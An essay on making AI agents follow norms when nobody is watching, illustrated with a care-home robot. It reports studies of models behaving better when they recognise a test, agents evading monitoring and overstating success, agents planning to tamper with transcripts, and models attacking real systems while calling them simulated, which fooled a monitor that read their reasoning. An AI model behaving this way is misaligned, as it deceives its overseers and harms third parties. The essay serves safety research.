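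Changing one line of a prompt gives cleaner evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, then added a line telling them it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1's cheating hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent, but Claude Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 per cent. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Anthropic has also damped one of a model's internal representations of being tested, which moderately increased misaligned behaviour, according to a system card quoted in Ivanov's online discussion.

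Other results suggest the opposite. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured made its behaviour much better if the description was correct and much worse if it was not. This is also consistent with sanction avoidance, since a model avoiding sanctions has to know what the observer disapproves of as well as whether anyone is watching. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test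 and acting on that recognition were separate abilities.

Models are getting better at recognising tests, or at least mention them more. OpenAI reports in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that during one stretch of training for its o3 model, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment exercises, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Broader reasoning about grading and oversight also increased, but reviewers confirmed it in only about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. Chow reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within months.

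Developers seldom measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Transformer reported that Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, said the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because it so often recognised the tests.

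Records of real use avoid part of this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in about 2 per cent of sessions. If these agents followed norms only to avoid sanctions, and expected little checking, the rates might be higher. But nobody knows in how many sessions a violation would have benefited the agent, and the figures leave out any violations the transcripts did not reveal.

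### Better detection

More checking helps, but the location of checks matters as much as their number. In the corridor example, complaints followed 25 per cent of violations on average. That rate would have kept the robot knocking if it had not known where the risk was low. Moving checks from the nurses' station to random points along the corridor could therefore stop the violations without more checking. As Baum and colleagues point out, the robot would still break the rule for a large enough gain, in this case anything above 12.5 points.

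A developer can come closer to checking everything. OpenAI reports that it monitors all internal use of GPT-6 Astra, including the model's written reasoning. But a system that expects to be checked may put its effort into defeating the check. Baum and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, many of them facing impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Believing that the scorer would read their transcripts, at least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset expressed interest in tampering with them, though apparently nobody had ever set up such a check.

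Better tests can at least reveal more before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. The new models suspected a test about as rarely in these conversations as in real use. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed substantially between models. The method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a standard set of difficult prompts. But the method badly underestimated one form of cheating, which turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. It also counts only misbehaviour that its graders recognise, so a well-disguised violation would be missing from both the forecast and the later check.

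### Larger penalties and reputation

If only 5 per cent of violations draw a complaint, the home could raise the penalty for a complaint from 50 points to 250. The expected penalty for barging in would then be 12.5 points, and the robot would knock. But the higher penalty also gives the robot more to gain from hiding violations. Reducing the chance of a complaint from 5 to 1 per cent saves it 2 points per violation when the penalty is 50, and 10 points when the penalty is 250. At 1 per cent, the robot would again gain by barging in. The higher penalty also applies to mistaken complaints, so the robot might stop delivering trays to a resident who complains unfairly.

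Reputation makes being caught once more damaging, because the agent also loses future dealings. It works best when others can connect an agent's conduct to a lasting identity, which is one reason the Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes using certificates and reputation networks together. But a reputation reflects only the conduct people noticed. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that someone who keeps agreements even when cheating would go unnoticed can do better than someone who cheats when it is safe. According to Baum and colleagues, his argument requires that others can read people's dispositions better than chance and exclude cheats from future cooperation, and neither condition holds for trained models.

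### Making the owner liable

Liability places the cost on someone who certainly responds to money. If the care home has to compensate residents whose privacy the robot violates, the manager has a reason to buy a better robot, check on it or restrict what it can do. The essay also recommends that agents tell their owners what sanctions a course of action is likely to bring, which would let the manager decide knowing the risk.

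But the manager can make the same calculation as the robot. If few violations lead to a claim, and knocking on every door means employing another assistant, the manager may prefer to pay the occasional claim. Liability has one advantage over punishing the robot, which is that an owner can make some violations impossible. Baum and colleagues want this done for norms that no gain should outweigh, and they argue that the law must require it because competition will lead companies to cut such safeguards first. A lock that opens only after a knock and a pause would work for bedroom doors, but no similar device can reliably stop a robot that talks to visitors from mentioning a resident's health.

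## Building in norms that the system follows without sanctions

A lock on a bedroom door keeps the robot out whatever it is trying to do, but most of the other measures work only if somebody notices a violation. To get the robot to knock when nobody is watching, a builder needs some counterpart of internalization. Experiments give a rough idea of how common internalization is in people and how much it depends on what others do.

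### A red light that nobody enforces

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) had online participants move a circle across a screen, past a traffic light and over a finishing line. Each participant started with $1 and lost 5 cents per second until the circle finished. The light stayed red for 12 seconds. The instructions said that the rule was to wait for green, but that the fastest players would earn the most. Nobody punished participants who went through on red, nobody else lost anything by it, and the researchers could not identify them.

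Even so, 70 per cent waited. The figure was 58 per cent among participants who first had to answer questions about how the payments worked. People who waited gave up about half of what they could have earned. About 60 per cent also waited in a version with only a grey area and a cross, so familiarity with traffic lights does not explain the result.

People can feel that others expect something of them even when they are alone. In a separate group of observers, about 90 per cent thought that most people would disapprove of breaking the rule, even though it was pointless. Gächter and colleagues therefore asked further participants what they would do if few, some or most other people waited, or if the same proportions disapproved of violations. About 23 per cent would wait in every case, which is the study's best evidence of internalization. About 30 per cent would wait only if enough others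 waited or disapproved of violations, so they would follow a norm unwatched only while it seemed to have that support.

Sanctions raised compliance less than one might expect. When breaking the rule also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, compliance rose from 55 to 61 per cent. Adding a 10 per cent chance of losing all one's earnings made almost no difference, but a 90 per cent chance raised compliance to 78 per cent.

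The temptations behind these figures were small, since waiting cost only 50 or 60 cents. Participants may also have waited to please the researchers, who had stated the rule. Gächter and colleagues reply that every rule is a demand from somebody, so this is part of what they wanted to study. The reply is fair for rules that an authority announces. But a care assistant alone at a bedroom door is following a rule that the staff may never have put into words, and the experiment provides little evidence about such rules.

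### Why internalization could pay

A person who follows a norm unwatched gives up something for no visible return, so it is not obvious why this behavior would have evolved. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, simulated individuals who choose whether to join in collective work and whether to punish those who don't. This work included defending the group against predators and competing with other groups, according to NIMBioS, a mathematical biology institute. The individuals maximize a utility function that at first gives norms no weight. If the ability to internalize norms evolves, they value following a norm for its own sake.

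In this model, the ability to internalize norms evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders. Promoting participation alone was not effective. Internalization therefore evolved alongside sanctions and did not simply replace them. Most individuals internalized norms to an intermediate degree. In some cases, a few would sacrifice almost anything for the group, and norms did not affect a few others at all.

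Internalizing norms may also attract partners. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* argues that members of a group that depends on sharing food benefit from preferring partners who find sharing rewarding in itself. But motives are difficult to see, so people have to rely on signals that are hard to fake.

A robot has no ancestors to inherit such a trait from, and its builder can choose how far it internalizes any norm. But internalization has a direct benefit in robots too. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010) point out in *Norm internalization in artificial societies* that it takes fewer resources than social control and is more reliable, so the home wouldn't need somebody in the corridor to watch the robot.

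### A motive, a habit and a belief

"Internalization" can mean that an assistant wants to knock, knocks without thinking about it, or believes that knocking is right. One of these can be present without the others. An assistant may knock from habit while thinking it silly, or believe in knocking but skip it when lunch is late. *How we learn social norms* draws a similar distinction between three ways a person can take on a new norm: as one of their own values, as what the majority does, or as a default when no alternative presents itself.

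The traffic-light experiment does not separate them. Molleman, in the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), attributes the result partly to "a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules". But waiting for a coloured dot served no purpose, and the main experiment did not ask participants whether they thought the rule legitimate. The questions about payment lowered compliance by 12 points, which suggests that for some people waiting was closer to a habit that gave way once they thought about the money. (The questions may also have corrected misunderstandings.)

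For a builder, habits, motives and beliefs differ in how they fail. A habit persists after the norm has changed, a motive can lose to a stronger one, and someone can be argued out of a belief.

### Older agents that stop calculating

Andrighetto and colleagues built an early artificial version of this habit by extending EMIL, an agent design that learned norms by observing others, into EMIL-I-A. In a later version, an agent starts by weighing the gain from a violation against the chance of punishment. It also scores how active each norm seems in the group. Other agents' compliance and explicit reminders raise the score, and unpunished violations lower it. Once the score reaches its maximum and the agent has made the same decision ten times in a row, the agent stops calculating and complies automatically. It starts calculating again if the score falls to zero and a rival norm has a higher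 score.

In a simulated market of 50 agents that could share services, the number of successful exchanges rose with the number of internalizers. The comparison was a weak test, because the other agents learned only from their own payoffs and so took services without ever providing any. The design works well when norms change, but it makes the agent's private conduct depend on what others do in public, as it did for the conditional participants at the red light.

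BOID, the older design with a separate store of obligations, does not internalize norms in this sense. The agent treats an obligation as an outside demand and ranks it against its own desires. In self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, this would be a halfway stage, because a fully internalized norm becomes one of the person's own aims. But the halfway stage has an advantage for engineers, because the norms stay in an explicit record where staff can correct them.

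### A fixed inner cost

The robot in the corridor gains 10 points by entering without knocking. Suppose its builder deducts 20 points for every violation, whether or not anyone complains. The chance of detection then no longer affects its choice, and the robot knocks at both ends of the corridor. But if entering without knocking would gain it 30 points, it still does so, because the gain exceeds the deduction.

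The same thing happens gradually with norms that people can follow to a greater or lesser degree. *Modelling social norms* describes a model by Gavrilets in which a person loses utility by departing from a personal standard. With the terms for peers and authorities left out, it reads

U = material payoff − ½A(x − y)²

where x is what the person does, y is the personal standard and A is how much departures matter. Suppose the robot's standard is to wait 10 seconds after knocking, A is 1, and each second of waiting costs 2 points. Its best choice is x = y − 2/A, or 8 seconds. If a busy lunch raises the cost to 8 points a second, it waits 2 seconds.

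In Gavrilets' model, people also adjust their standard (y) to fit their own conduct (x): new y = y + α(x − y). If α is 0.1 and each second of waiting loses the robot 2 points, the robot waits two seconds less than its standard, so the standard falls by 0.2 seconds a visit. After 40 visits the robot no longer waits at all. People may well excuse themselves this way, but a builder has no reason to copy it. The robot's standard should change when residents or staff ask for something different, and never merely because the robot has fallen short of it.

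Staff could detect this failure by comparing waiting times on quiet and busy days. It would be harder to detect that the robot counts a knock on an already opening door as knocking. The robot incurs the internal penalty only when it recognises a violation, so in this case it would incur none. A builder can write such a penalty into a planner that scores its options, but a language model has no line of code where the penalty could go. Training has to approximate it, and trainers can't penalise violations they fail to detect.

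### Character and written principles

Anthropic tries to train something closer to a character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains how the company wants its Claude models to behave and why. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), the company uses it to generate training data and rank responses. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a related method, trains a model to recall written safety rules and reason through them before it answers.

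Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, partly because of how training spreads. They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the user. They therefore explain the rules they do impose, in the hope that the model will agree with them. Of the three meanings, they are aiming for belief, but they also want to shape the model's view of what sort of agent it is. People seem to internalize something similar. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* argues that people internalize their membership of a group as well as its norms, and that the two together affect behaviour.

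A robot trained this way could knock on a resident's door even when the corridor is empty, because it cares about the resident's privacy, without having to predict who is listening. It could also work out for itself that a deaf resident needs a different signal. Changing the principles themselves is slower because it requires retraining.

Failures are also hard to recognise, because the system can give plausible reasons for whatever it does. Publishing the principles helps outsiders a little. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany says Claude's constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency, although many parts state broad principles rather than clear-cut rules. Outsiders can compare an act with a broad principle, but they may disagree about whether the act violated it.

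### Trained norms and a misread situation

A disposition to respect real people's property won't restrain a system that concludes no real people are involved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases of this general kind. In each, testers gave a Claude model a fictional target to break into and told it it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the models attacked real systems.

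Anthropic at first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. If so, the trained norms were sound, but the models had misjudged the situation. Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour partly fits this explanation. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran the model with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

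Claude Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic reran the model from various points, editing the evidence about whether the surroundings were real. Stronger signs that they were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the same model, shown single outputs without the history, were much more likely to read them as coming from a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

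So misreading the situation was partly a way of getting round the norm. Later models still do some of this. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had treated at least part of the situation as fake. Because the situation was in fact simulated, the percentages are a poor guide to conduct in real settings. But a system that drops a norm whenever it suspects a simulation may also break that norm in a real setting that it mistakes for one. A tray robot that had practised in a virtual home could make this mistake if it took an unusually quiet corridor as a sign that it was back in the simulation.

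Training can reduce the problem. Anthropic has built exercises in which the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. It gave more of these exercises to a branch of Mythos 5 that started from a midpoint in training, then compared the branch with the released model. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the branch averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic had also trained a version of Mythos 5 with a few early exercises, but chose one without them, which employees found more usable. It now regards removing the exercises as a mistake.

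### An inner judge that does not hear the excuses

Adam Smith thought that people deceive themselves about their own conduct, both while they act and when they look back on it. His remedy was to imagine how an impartial spectator, who knows the facts and has no stake in the outcome, would judge them. A builder could approximate this with a second model that reviews each planned action and predicts whether a well-informed, disinterested member of the household would approve. Unlike a prediction of complaints, this prediction assumes an onlooker who sees everything, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone is actually present.

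The incidents suggest that such a judge, acting as an impartial spectator, should see what the agent saw and what it proposes to do, but not the agent's justification. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, also a language model, on the records of what Mythos 5 had done. When the records included Mythos 5's written reasoning, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. When the reasoning was left out, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

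Hiding the reasoning can also hide evidence of harm. The same monitor caught a different model's incident mainly because that model's reasoning described the harm. Two judges, only one of which reads the reasoning, would cover both cases. They would have to work quickly, because a spectator has to decide before the robot opens the door, whereas Anthropic's monitor reviewed actions after the fact.

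Norm changes are fairly easy to handle, as staff can give the judge an updated account of what the household expects. The judge's mistakes are harder to deal with. A judge that runs on the same model as the robot is likely to share its blind spots, and a different model may share many of them, given how much language models' errors overlapped in the studies of everyday norms. The builder also should not reward the robot in training for the judge's approval without other checks, because the robot might learn to win approval without following the norms, treating the judge as one more observer to satisfy.

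### Filters outside the system

A filter can block an act without changing what the system is trying to do. The classifiers that Anthropic attaches to its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that the company studied in depth. Anthropic leaves them out of cybersecurity tests because they would flag so much of the intended work. A more permissive filter, made for coding agents, would have denied 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of an internal research model's, perhaps because that model's attack looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

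Agents respond differently to being blocked. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. A filter can therefore stop even an agent that hasn't internalized the norm at all, as long as it recognises every variant of the forbidden act. It also leaves a useful record of the attempts it blocks, though not of the violations it misses. If the lock on the bedroom doors stops the robot thirty times a day, the staff know that the robot hasn't learned to knock.

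Filters work worst when circumstances change. A lock that opens only after a knock would keep the robot out of the deaf resident's room until somebody reprogrammed the lock, even if the robot had learned to flick the light switch instead of knocking.

### Whether a machine needs guilt or shame

In people, feelings accompany internalized norms. Gächter and colleagues found that participants who were more prone to shame waited at the red light more often, and *How we learn social norms* notes that people who have internalized a norm react emotionally when somebody else breaks it. These findings don't show that a machine would need guilt or shame to internalize a norm.

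The inference looks weaker given what these feelings do. Guilt makes a violation unpleasant even when nobody else knows about it, so people avoid acts they expect to feel guilty about. It also keeps their attention on what they did, and they may act differently next time. An internal penalty can deter violations and further training can correct later behavior, with no feeling involved. The link with shame is only a correlation, and shame would be a poor thing to copy on its own. It has a lot to do with how one looks to others, so a robot with only shame might behave well only when it expected to be observed.

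A better argument for real feelings concerns trust. If people look for partners who are motivated from within, and guilt is hard to fake, a colleague's obvious remorse is evidence of how that colleague behaves unobserved. A robot's apology doesn't provide this evidence, because a builder can easily program one. But builders can learn more from testing a machine than from an apology, and they can test it in ways nobody can test a colleague. They can put it back in the same situation a hundred times and vary who seems to be watching. Anthropic found in this way that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

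For securing compliance, then, the function of guilt is what matters. This evidence does not bear on whether a machine could also feel guilt.

Copying the function also carries a risk. If admitting a violation triggers the internal penalty, the system benefits from not admitting it, and may come to interpret the evidence as showing no violation, as people also do. The part of the system that decides whether it has broken a norm should therefore be separate from the part that receives the penalty, which is another reason to have an independent judge.

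### Fixing a few norms and learning the rest

The more firmly a builder fixes a norm, the less the robot can adapt when a community does things differently. Letting the robot internalize whatever it learns would also be a mistake. Gächter and colleagues warn that people's readiness to follow rules extends to bad norms and to orders to commit atrocities.

Askell and colleagues propose combining good judgement with a minimal set of firm rules. They think firm rules make most sense where mistakes are severe, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. They want Claude to keep to its hard constraints, such as the ban on helping to make biological weapons, even when someone has convinced it that ethics requires breaking them.

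Human societies may adopt rigid rules for a similar reason. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* that such rules help people manage ambiguity about whether somebody is failing to cooperate. An assistant who walks in unannounced may have a good reason or may just be in a hurry, and colleagues often can't tell which. If the rule is always to knock, they don't need to work out the assistant's reason.

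The wording of the fixed norm matters as much as its firmness. "Always knock" fails with the deaf resident, whereas "give residents a fair chance to refuse entry" lets the staff decide how. The napkin norm has no such purpose, so the builder could instead fix a more general commitment to do what the household demands, within the limits set by the firm rules. The robot would then keep folding triangles, even unwatched, until the staff stopped doing so.

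Broad wording, however, leaves more to interpret. In Anthropic's tests, one form of biased reasoning was to argue that publishing a package to a software registry wasn't really attacking the registry. A robot under time pressure might similarly treat two seconds as a fair chance to refuse. The most serious prohibitions therefore need concrete wording, such as never telling a visitor about a resident's health unless the resident has agreed, while broader wording is enough where mistakes are easy to correct. The list of concrete rules should be short, because people have to amend it by hand whenever the home changes its policy.

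## Resolving conflicts between norms

Even a robot that follows the care home's norms when no one is watching can't always follow all of them at once. Suppose the tray robot is pushing the lunch trolley along a corridor when a resident calls out from a private bedroom. Under the home's norms, the robot should answer calls, but it should not enter a bedroom uninvited or leave the trolley, with its hot soup, unattended.

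### Real conflicts and apparent ones

Norms conflict when every available act breaks at least one of them. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) describes such a conflict as two obligations that an agent cannot fulfil together.

Many conflicts at the bedroom door are only apparent. If the resident called "Come in!", the robot has been invited in. If the resident is shouting at somebody on the phone, they aren't calling for anyone to come. If a nurse is standing nearby, the robot can answer through the door and ask the nurse to go in. The conflict is real if the resident cries for help and then doesn't respond to a knock, and nobody else is nearby. So the robot should look for another interpretation of the situation, and for an action that satisfies both norms, before it considers which norm to break.

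Norms can also overlap to different degrees. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, calls a conflict direct if both norms concern the same act, such as when the manager says "Go into Room 6" and later "Don't go into Room 6". It is indirect if one norm covers a special case of the other, such as a ban on entering bedrooms and permission to enter them with medicine. The norms about calls and bedrooms have an intersecting conflict. The robot can answer some calls from the corridor, and it could enter some bedrooms where nobody has called, but the norms conflict when it would have to enter a bedroom to answer a call.

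Standard deontic logic breaks down when obligations conflict. It allows a reasoner to combine two obligations into one, so a robot that ought to enter and ought not to enter ought to both enter and not enter, which is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so every other action becomes obligatory too, a problem logicians call explosion. According to Kasenberg and Scheutz, every way of preventing explosion within the logic gives up or weakens some principle that had seemed self-evident. They would rather have the robot work out which norms it can best obey.

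### Adding up the weights

The simplest way to resolve a conflict between norms is to give each norm a weight based on how strongly people demand it, which the builder could estimate from words such as "expected" or "forbidden". The robot adds up the weights of the norms that each possible act would break and chooses the act with the lowest total.

Suppose the norm about answering calls for help has a weight of 0.7, and the norms about bedrooms and the trolley have weights of 0.4 each (these numbers are invented). The trolley doesn't fit through the door, so going in breaks both the bedroom and trolley norms, which have a total weight of 0.8. Staying in the corridor breaks only the norm about answering calls. If the robot minimizes the total weight of the norms it breaks, it stays in the corridor while the resident calls for help.

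Weighing typically fails in this way, with minor norms adding up until they outweigh a serious one. The totals also depend on how the builder wrote the list. Without the trolley norm, the weight against going in would be only 0.4 and the robot would enter. If the list contained both "don't enter uninvited" and "respect privacy", going in once would count as two violations. In a log, this failure shows up as close totals with several weak norms on the winning side, and as decisions that flip when somebody adds a trivial rule.

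Adding up violations is sometimes right, though. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, points out that weights allow many small violations to count as worse than one large one. For example, a robot that woke ten residents so that one of them could have lunch on time would have made a poor choice, even if punctual lunches were the most important single norm involved.

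### Strict priority

A robot can instead rank the norms. It first discards every act that breaks the top norm, unless every available act breaks it. It then applies the next norm to the remaining acts, and so on. If answering calls for help ranks first, the robot discards staying in the corridor and goes in. It would do the same even if going in broke twenty norms of weight 0.4, because under strict priority no number of lower norms can outweigh a higher one.

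Alcaraz keeps norms separate from the agent's task and gives them strict priority. The agent learns to estimate how many violations each act will lead to and how much reward it will earn. It keeps the acts with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of these. In one example, a self-driving taxi can earn 100 points by stopping illegally in the road for a customer, or 60 by driving at the speed limit to a nearby parking space. It chooses the parking space, and would do so however large the reward for stopping in the road.

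Strictness can also let a small difference in expected violations decide the choice. An act with no expected violations and a reward of 10 beats one with 0.2 expected violations and a reward of 15. Alcaraz therefore offers a version with a tolerance margin. If the margin is 0.3, the agent treats both acts as acceptable and chooses the second because its reward is higher.

In Alcaraz's tests, a simulated taxi on a small grid had to collect a passenger under three traffic norms. In the basic version, it learned to do this without violations and scored 77 of a possible 79 points. But all three norms counted equally, and the taxi could collect the passenger without breaking any of them, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent would handle real conflicts between norms. Alcaraz suggests giving the agent a separate signal for each norm and ranking the norms, but did not test this.

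A fixed ranking typically fails because the importance of a norm depends on the situation. Knoks and Slavkovik, in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, make this objection to another learning system that ranks its values in one fixed order. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may matter more than somebody's welfare. Likewise, a resident who has fallen needs the robot to come in, but one who is undressed and calling for the newspaper would rather it stayed out. If "answer calls" always ranks first, the log will show the robot entering bedrooms whatever the reason for the call, and repeatedly violating residents' privacy.

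Kasenberg and Scheutz describe a compromise in which the robot first ranks norms, then uses weights only among norms of equal rank. A call for help could then rank above privacy and an ordinary request below it, while the trolley and other minor matters would share the lowest rank and be weighed against each other.

### Rules with exceptions

A defeasible norm holds unless certain exceptions apply. The home could tell the robot not to enter a bedroom uninvited unless somebody inside has called for help and doesn't respond to a knock. At the door, the robot confirms that nobody has invited it in, which makes the ban relevant. It then checks for exceptions, finds that one applies, and goes in, without needing to assign weights to the norms.

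Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Alcaraz represents them as arguments that defeat one another. In the taxi example, stopping in the road is banned. The taxi company argues that taxis are an exception, and the police reply that the exception doesn't hold if there is a parking space nearby, so the ban applies again. In the care home, a nurse's presence in the bedroom could likewise cancel the robot's permission to enter.

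Olson's calculus works out such exceptions from what a person says over time. A prohibition covers every specific way of doing the prohibited thing, so a ban on entering bedrooms includes entering Room 6 at noon. But an obligation to help doesn't require every kind of help, since any one of them would fulfil it. So if the manager has told the robot to help residents who call and not to enter bedrooms uninvited, then under the calculus it must not help by entering, whichever instruction came first. This is sensible if the robot can help in some other way, but the calculus forbids entering even when it can't.

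The manager can fix this by adding, "You may go in if someone calls for help." The calculus treats this later, narrower permission as an exception to the ban. But if the manager repeats the next day that the robot mustn't enter bedrooms uninvited, the calculus treats this as a change of mind and removes the permission, whereas a human assistant would probably take it as a reminder of the ban.

Olson and a colleague tested the calculus in SocialBot, a chat assistant that tells users what other users like. In one test, Plato says he likes juice and soda. He forbids the assistant to share his taste in drinks with Socrates, then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the assistant should decline to answer, because the general permission to mention juice doesn't cancel the specific ban on telling Socrates. SocialBot responded correctly in all 1,536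 constructed dialogues, which covered every type of conflict in the calculus.

This is good evidence that the program does what the calculus prescribes, but the dialogues involved only one kind of act, sharing a preference, and one person's rules at a time. Obligations also only made acts permissible and never prompted the assistant to act. A tray robot built this way could correctly establish that it may enter the bedroom and still not go in.

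A rule-based robot usually fails because an exception is missing, and the log will show that entry was forbidden and no exception applied. If a manager's reminder has cancelled an exception, the log will show that permission ended when the manager spoke. Both faults are easy to trace because the log records which rule was responsible.

Agents can also exploit exceptions. In one of Alcaraz's tests, the taxi waited until evening to do its job because an exception allowed it to drive fast then. If the robot may enter only after a resident has called for a full minute, it might wait out the minute instead of looking for a nurse. The log would contain no violations of the entry rule, but it would contain unusually many entries just after the minute was up.

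### Planning over time

So far the robot has judged a single act at a single moment. But if it stays in the corridor, it goes on breaking the norm about calls for as long as the resident needs help. Kasenberg and Scheutz take time into account by writing norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its main operators are G ("at every step from now on"), F ("at some later step") and U ("until"). The bedroom norm becomes

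G(in bedroom → invited)

The robot also needs a model of its surroundings, including the probability that each act leads to each outcome. At every step, it either keeps or suspends each norm. Suspending a norm costs its weight, and costs further in the future count for slightly less:

total cost = Σ γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

Here γ is the discount factor. The planner searches for the course of action with the lowest expected cost. The table applies this to the bedroom, with the same weights as before and γ at 0.99. Helping the resident and reaching the nurses' station each take two steps.

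| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stay in the corridor for ten steps | 6.69 |
| Go in and help | 1.59 |
| Fetch a nurse who is certainly at the station | 1.39 |
| Try the station, with a 25% chance that it is empty, then come back and go in | 2.12 |

Under simple weighing, the robot stays in the corridor. The planner instead sends it to get a nurse if one is sure to be there, and otherwise sends it into the bedroom, because each further step without help adds another 0.7 to the penalty.

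Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. They gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not interrupting people, 200 to avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 to preventing injury to humans. When the robot encountered a puddle that could damage it, it waited three steps for the water to evaporate, which incurred a penalty of 2.97. When it encountered broken glass, it vacuumed up the glass despite the damage to itself, because leaving the glass for even one step carried an expected penalty of at least 5,001.

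In the last scenario, the robot could also warn a person who was probably on the phone. It interrupted the call and then left the glass on the floor for good. The total penalty was about 104: 4 for the likely interruption and 100 for never having a clean room again. The second penalty is only 100 because future violations are discounted. If γ were 0.999 instead of 0.99, it would be about 1,000, and the robot would vacuum up the glass, for a penalty of 200. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether future violations should count for less.

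This kind of planner is therefore prone to suspending a low-weight norm permanently, which appears in the log as the same norm suspended at every step. The method also becomes impractical as norms accumulate, because each additional norm doubles the number of ways to keep or suspend them. In a home with 30 norms, the robot would face more than a billion combinations at every step. Someone also has to supply the weights and, in this version, all the probabilities.

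### Duties that arise from a violation

Suppose the robot goes in, finds that the resident has fallen, and calls a nurse. Because it entered a private room uninvited, it now has a duty to report the entry. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Norms and References Collide* that some norms require correcting a violation of another norm, such as by clearing broken glass off the floor.

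Standard deontic logic handles these duties badly, as Chisholm's puzzle about the neighbours showed. In this logic, an act is obligatory if the agent performs it in every ideal situation, where nobody breaks a norm. The robot never enters uninvited in an ideal situation, so it has no entry to report. If the home also forbids false reports, the logic implies that the robot ought not to report an entry. But the robot did enter, and the home's rule then requires it to report the entry. The two conclusions contradict each other, so the logic explodes again.

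Weighing and ranking avoid the contradiction, but they can lose the duty altogether, because the calculation ends once the robot has chosen an act and nothing in it leads to a report. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that an outweighed reason does not go away. Somebody who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child has done the right thing, but may still need to apologise for breaking the promise. A single reward number can't preserve this information because it merges all the reasons for and against an act, so the robot needs a separate record of which norms it broke.

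If an exception allows the robot to enter a room uninvited, the entry violates no norm, so a duty to report violations doesn't apply. The resident and the staff would still want to know that the robot had been there. The builder should therefore require the robot to report every uninvited entry, including those an exception permits.

Temporal logic can express this directly:

G(entered uninvited → F reported)

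F means only "at some later step", so however long a robot puts off its report, it has not yet definitely broken the rule. The rule needs a deadline, such as the end of the shift. Staff can then check the log for entries with no matching report by then.

### How language models rank norms

A robot that runs on a language model may have no explicit weights, ranking or exceptions for its norms. In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose describing such a model's priorities as a graph. An arrow runs from one instruction or value to another if the model favours the first in a given context. The arrows may change direction between contexts, which is often appropriate, as with the fallen resident and the newspaper.

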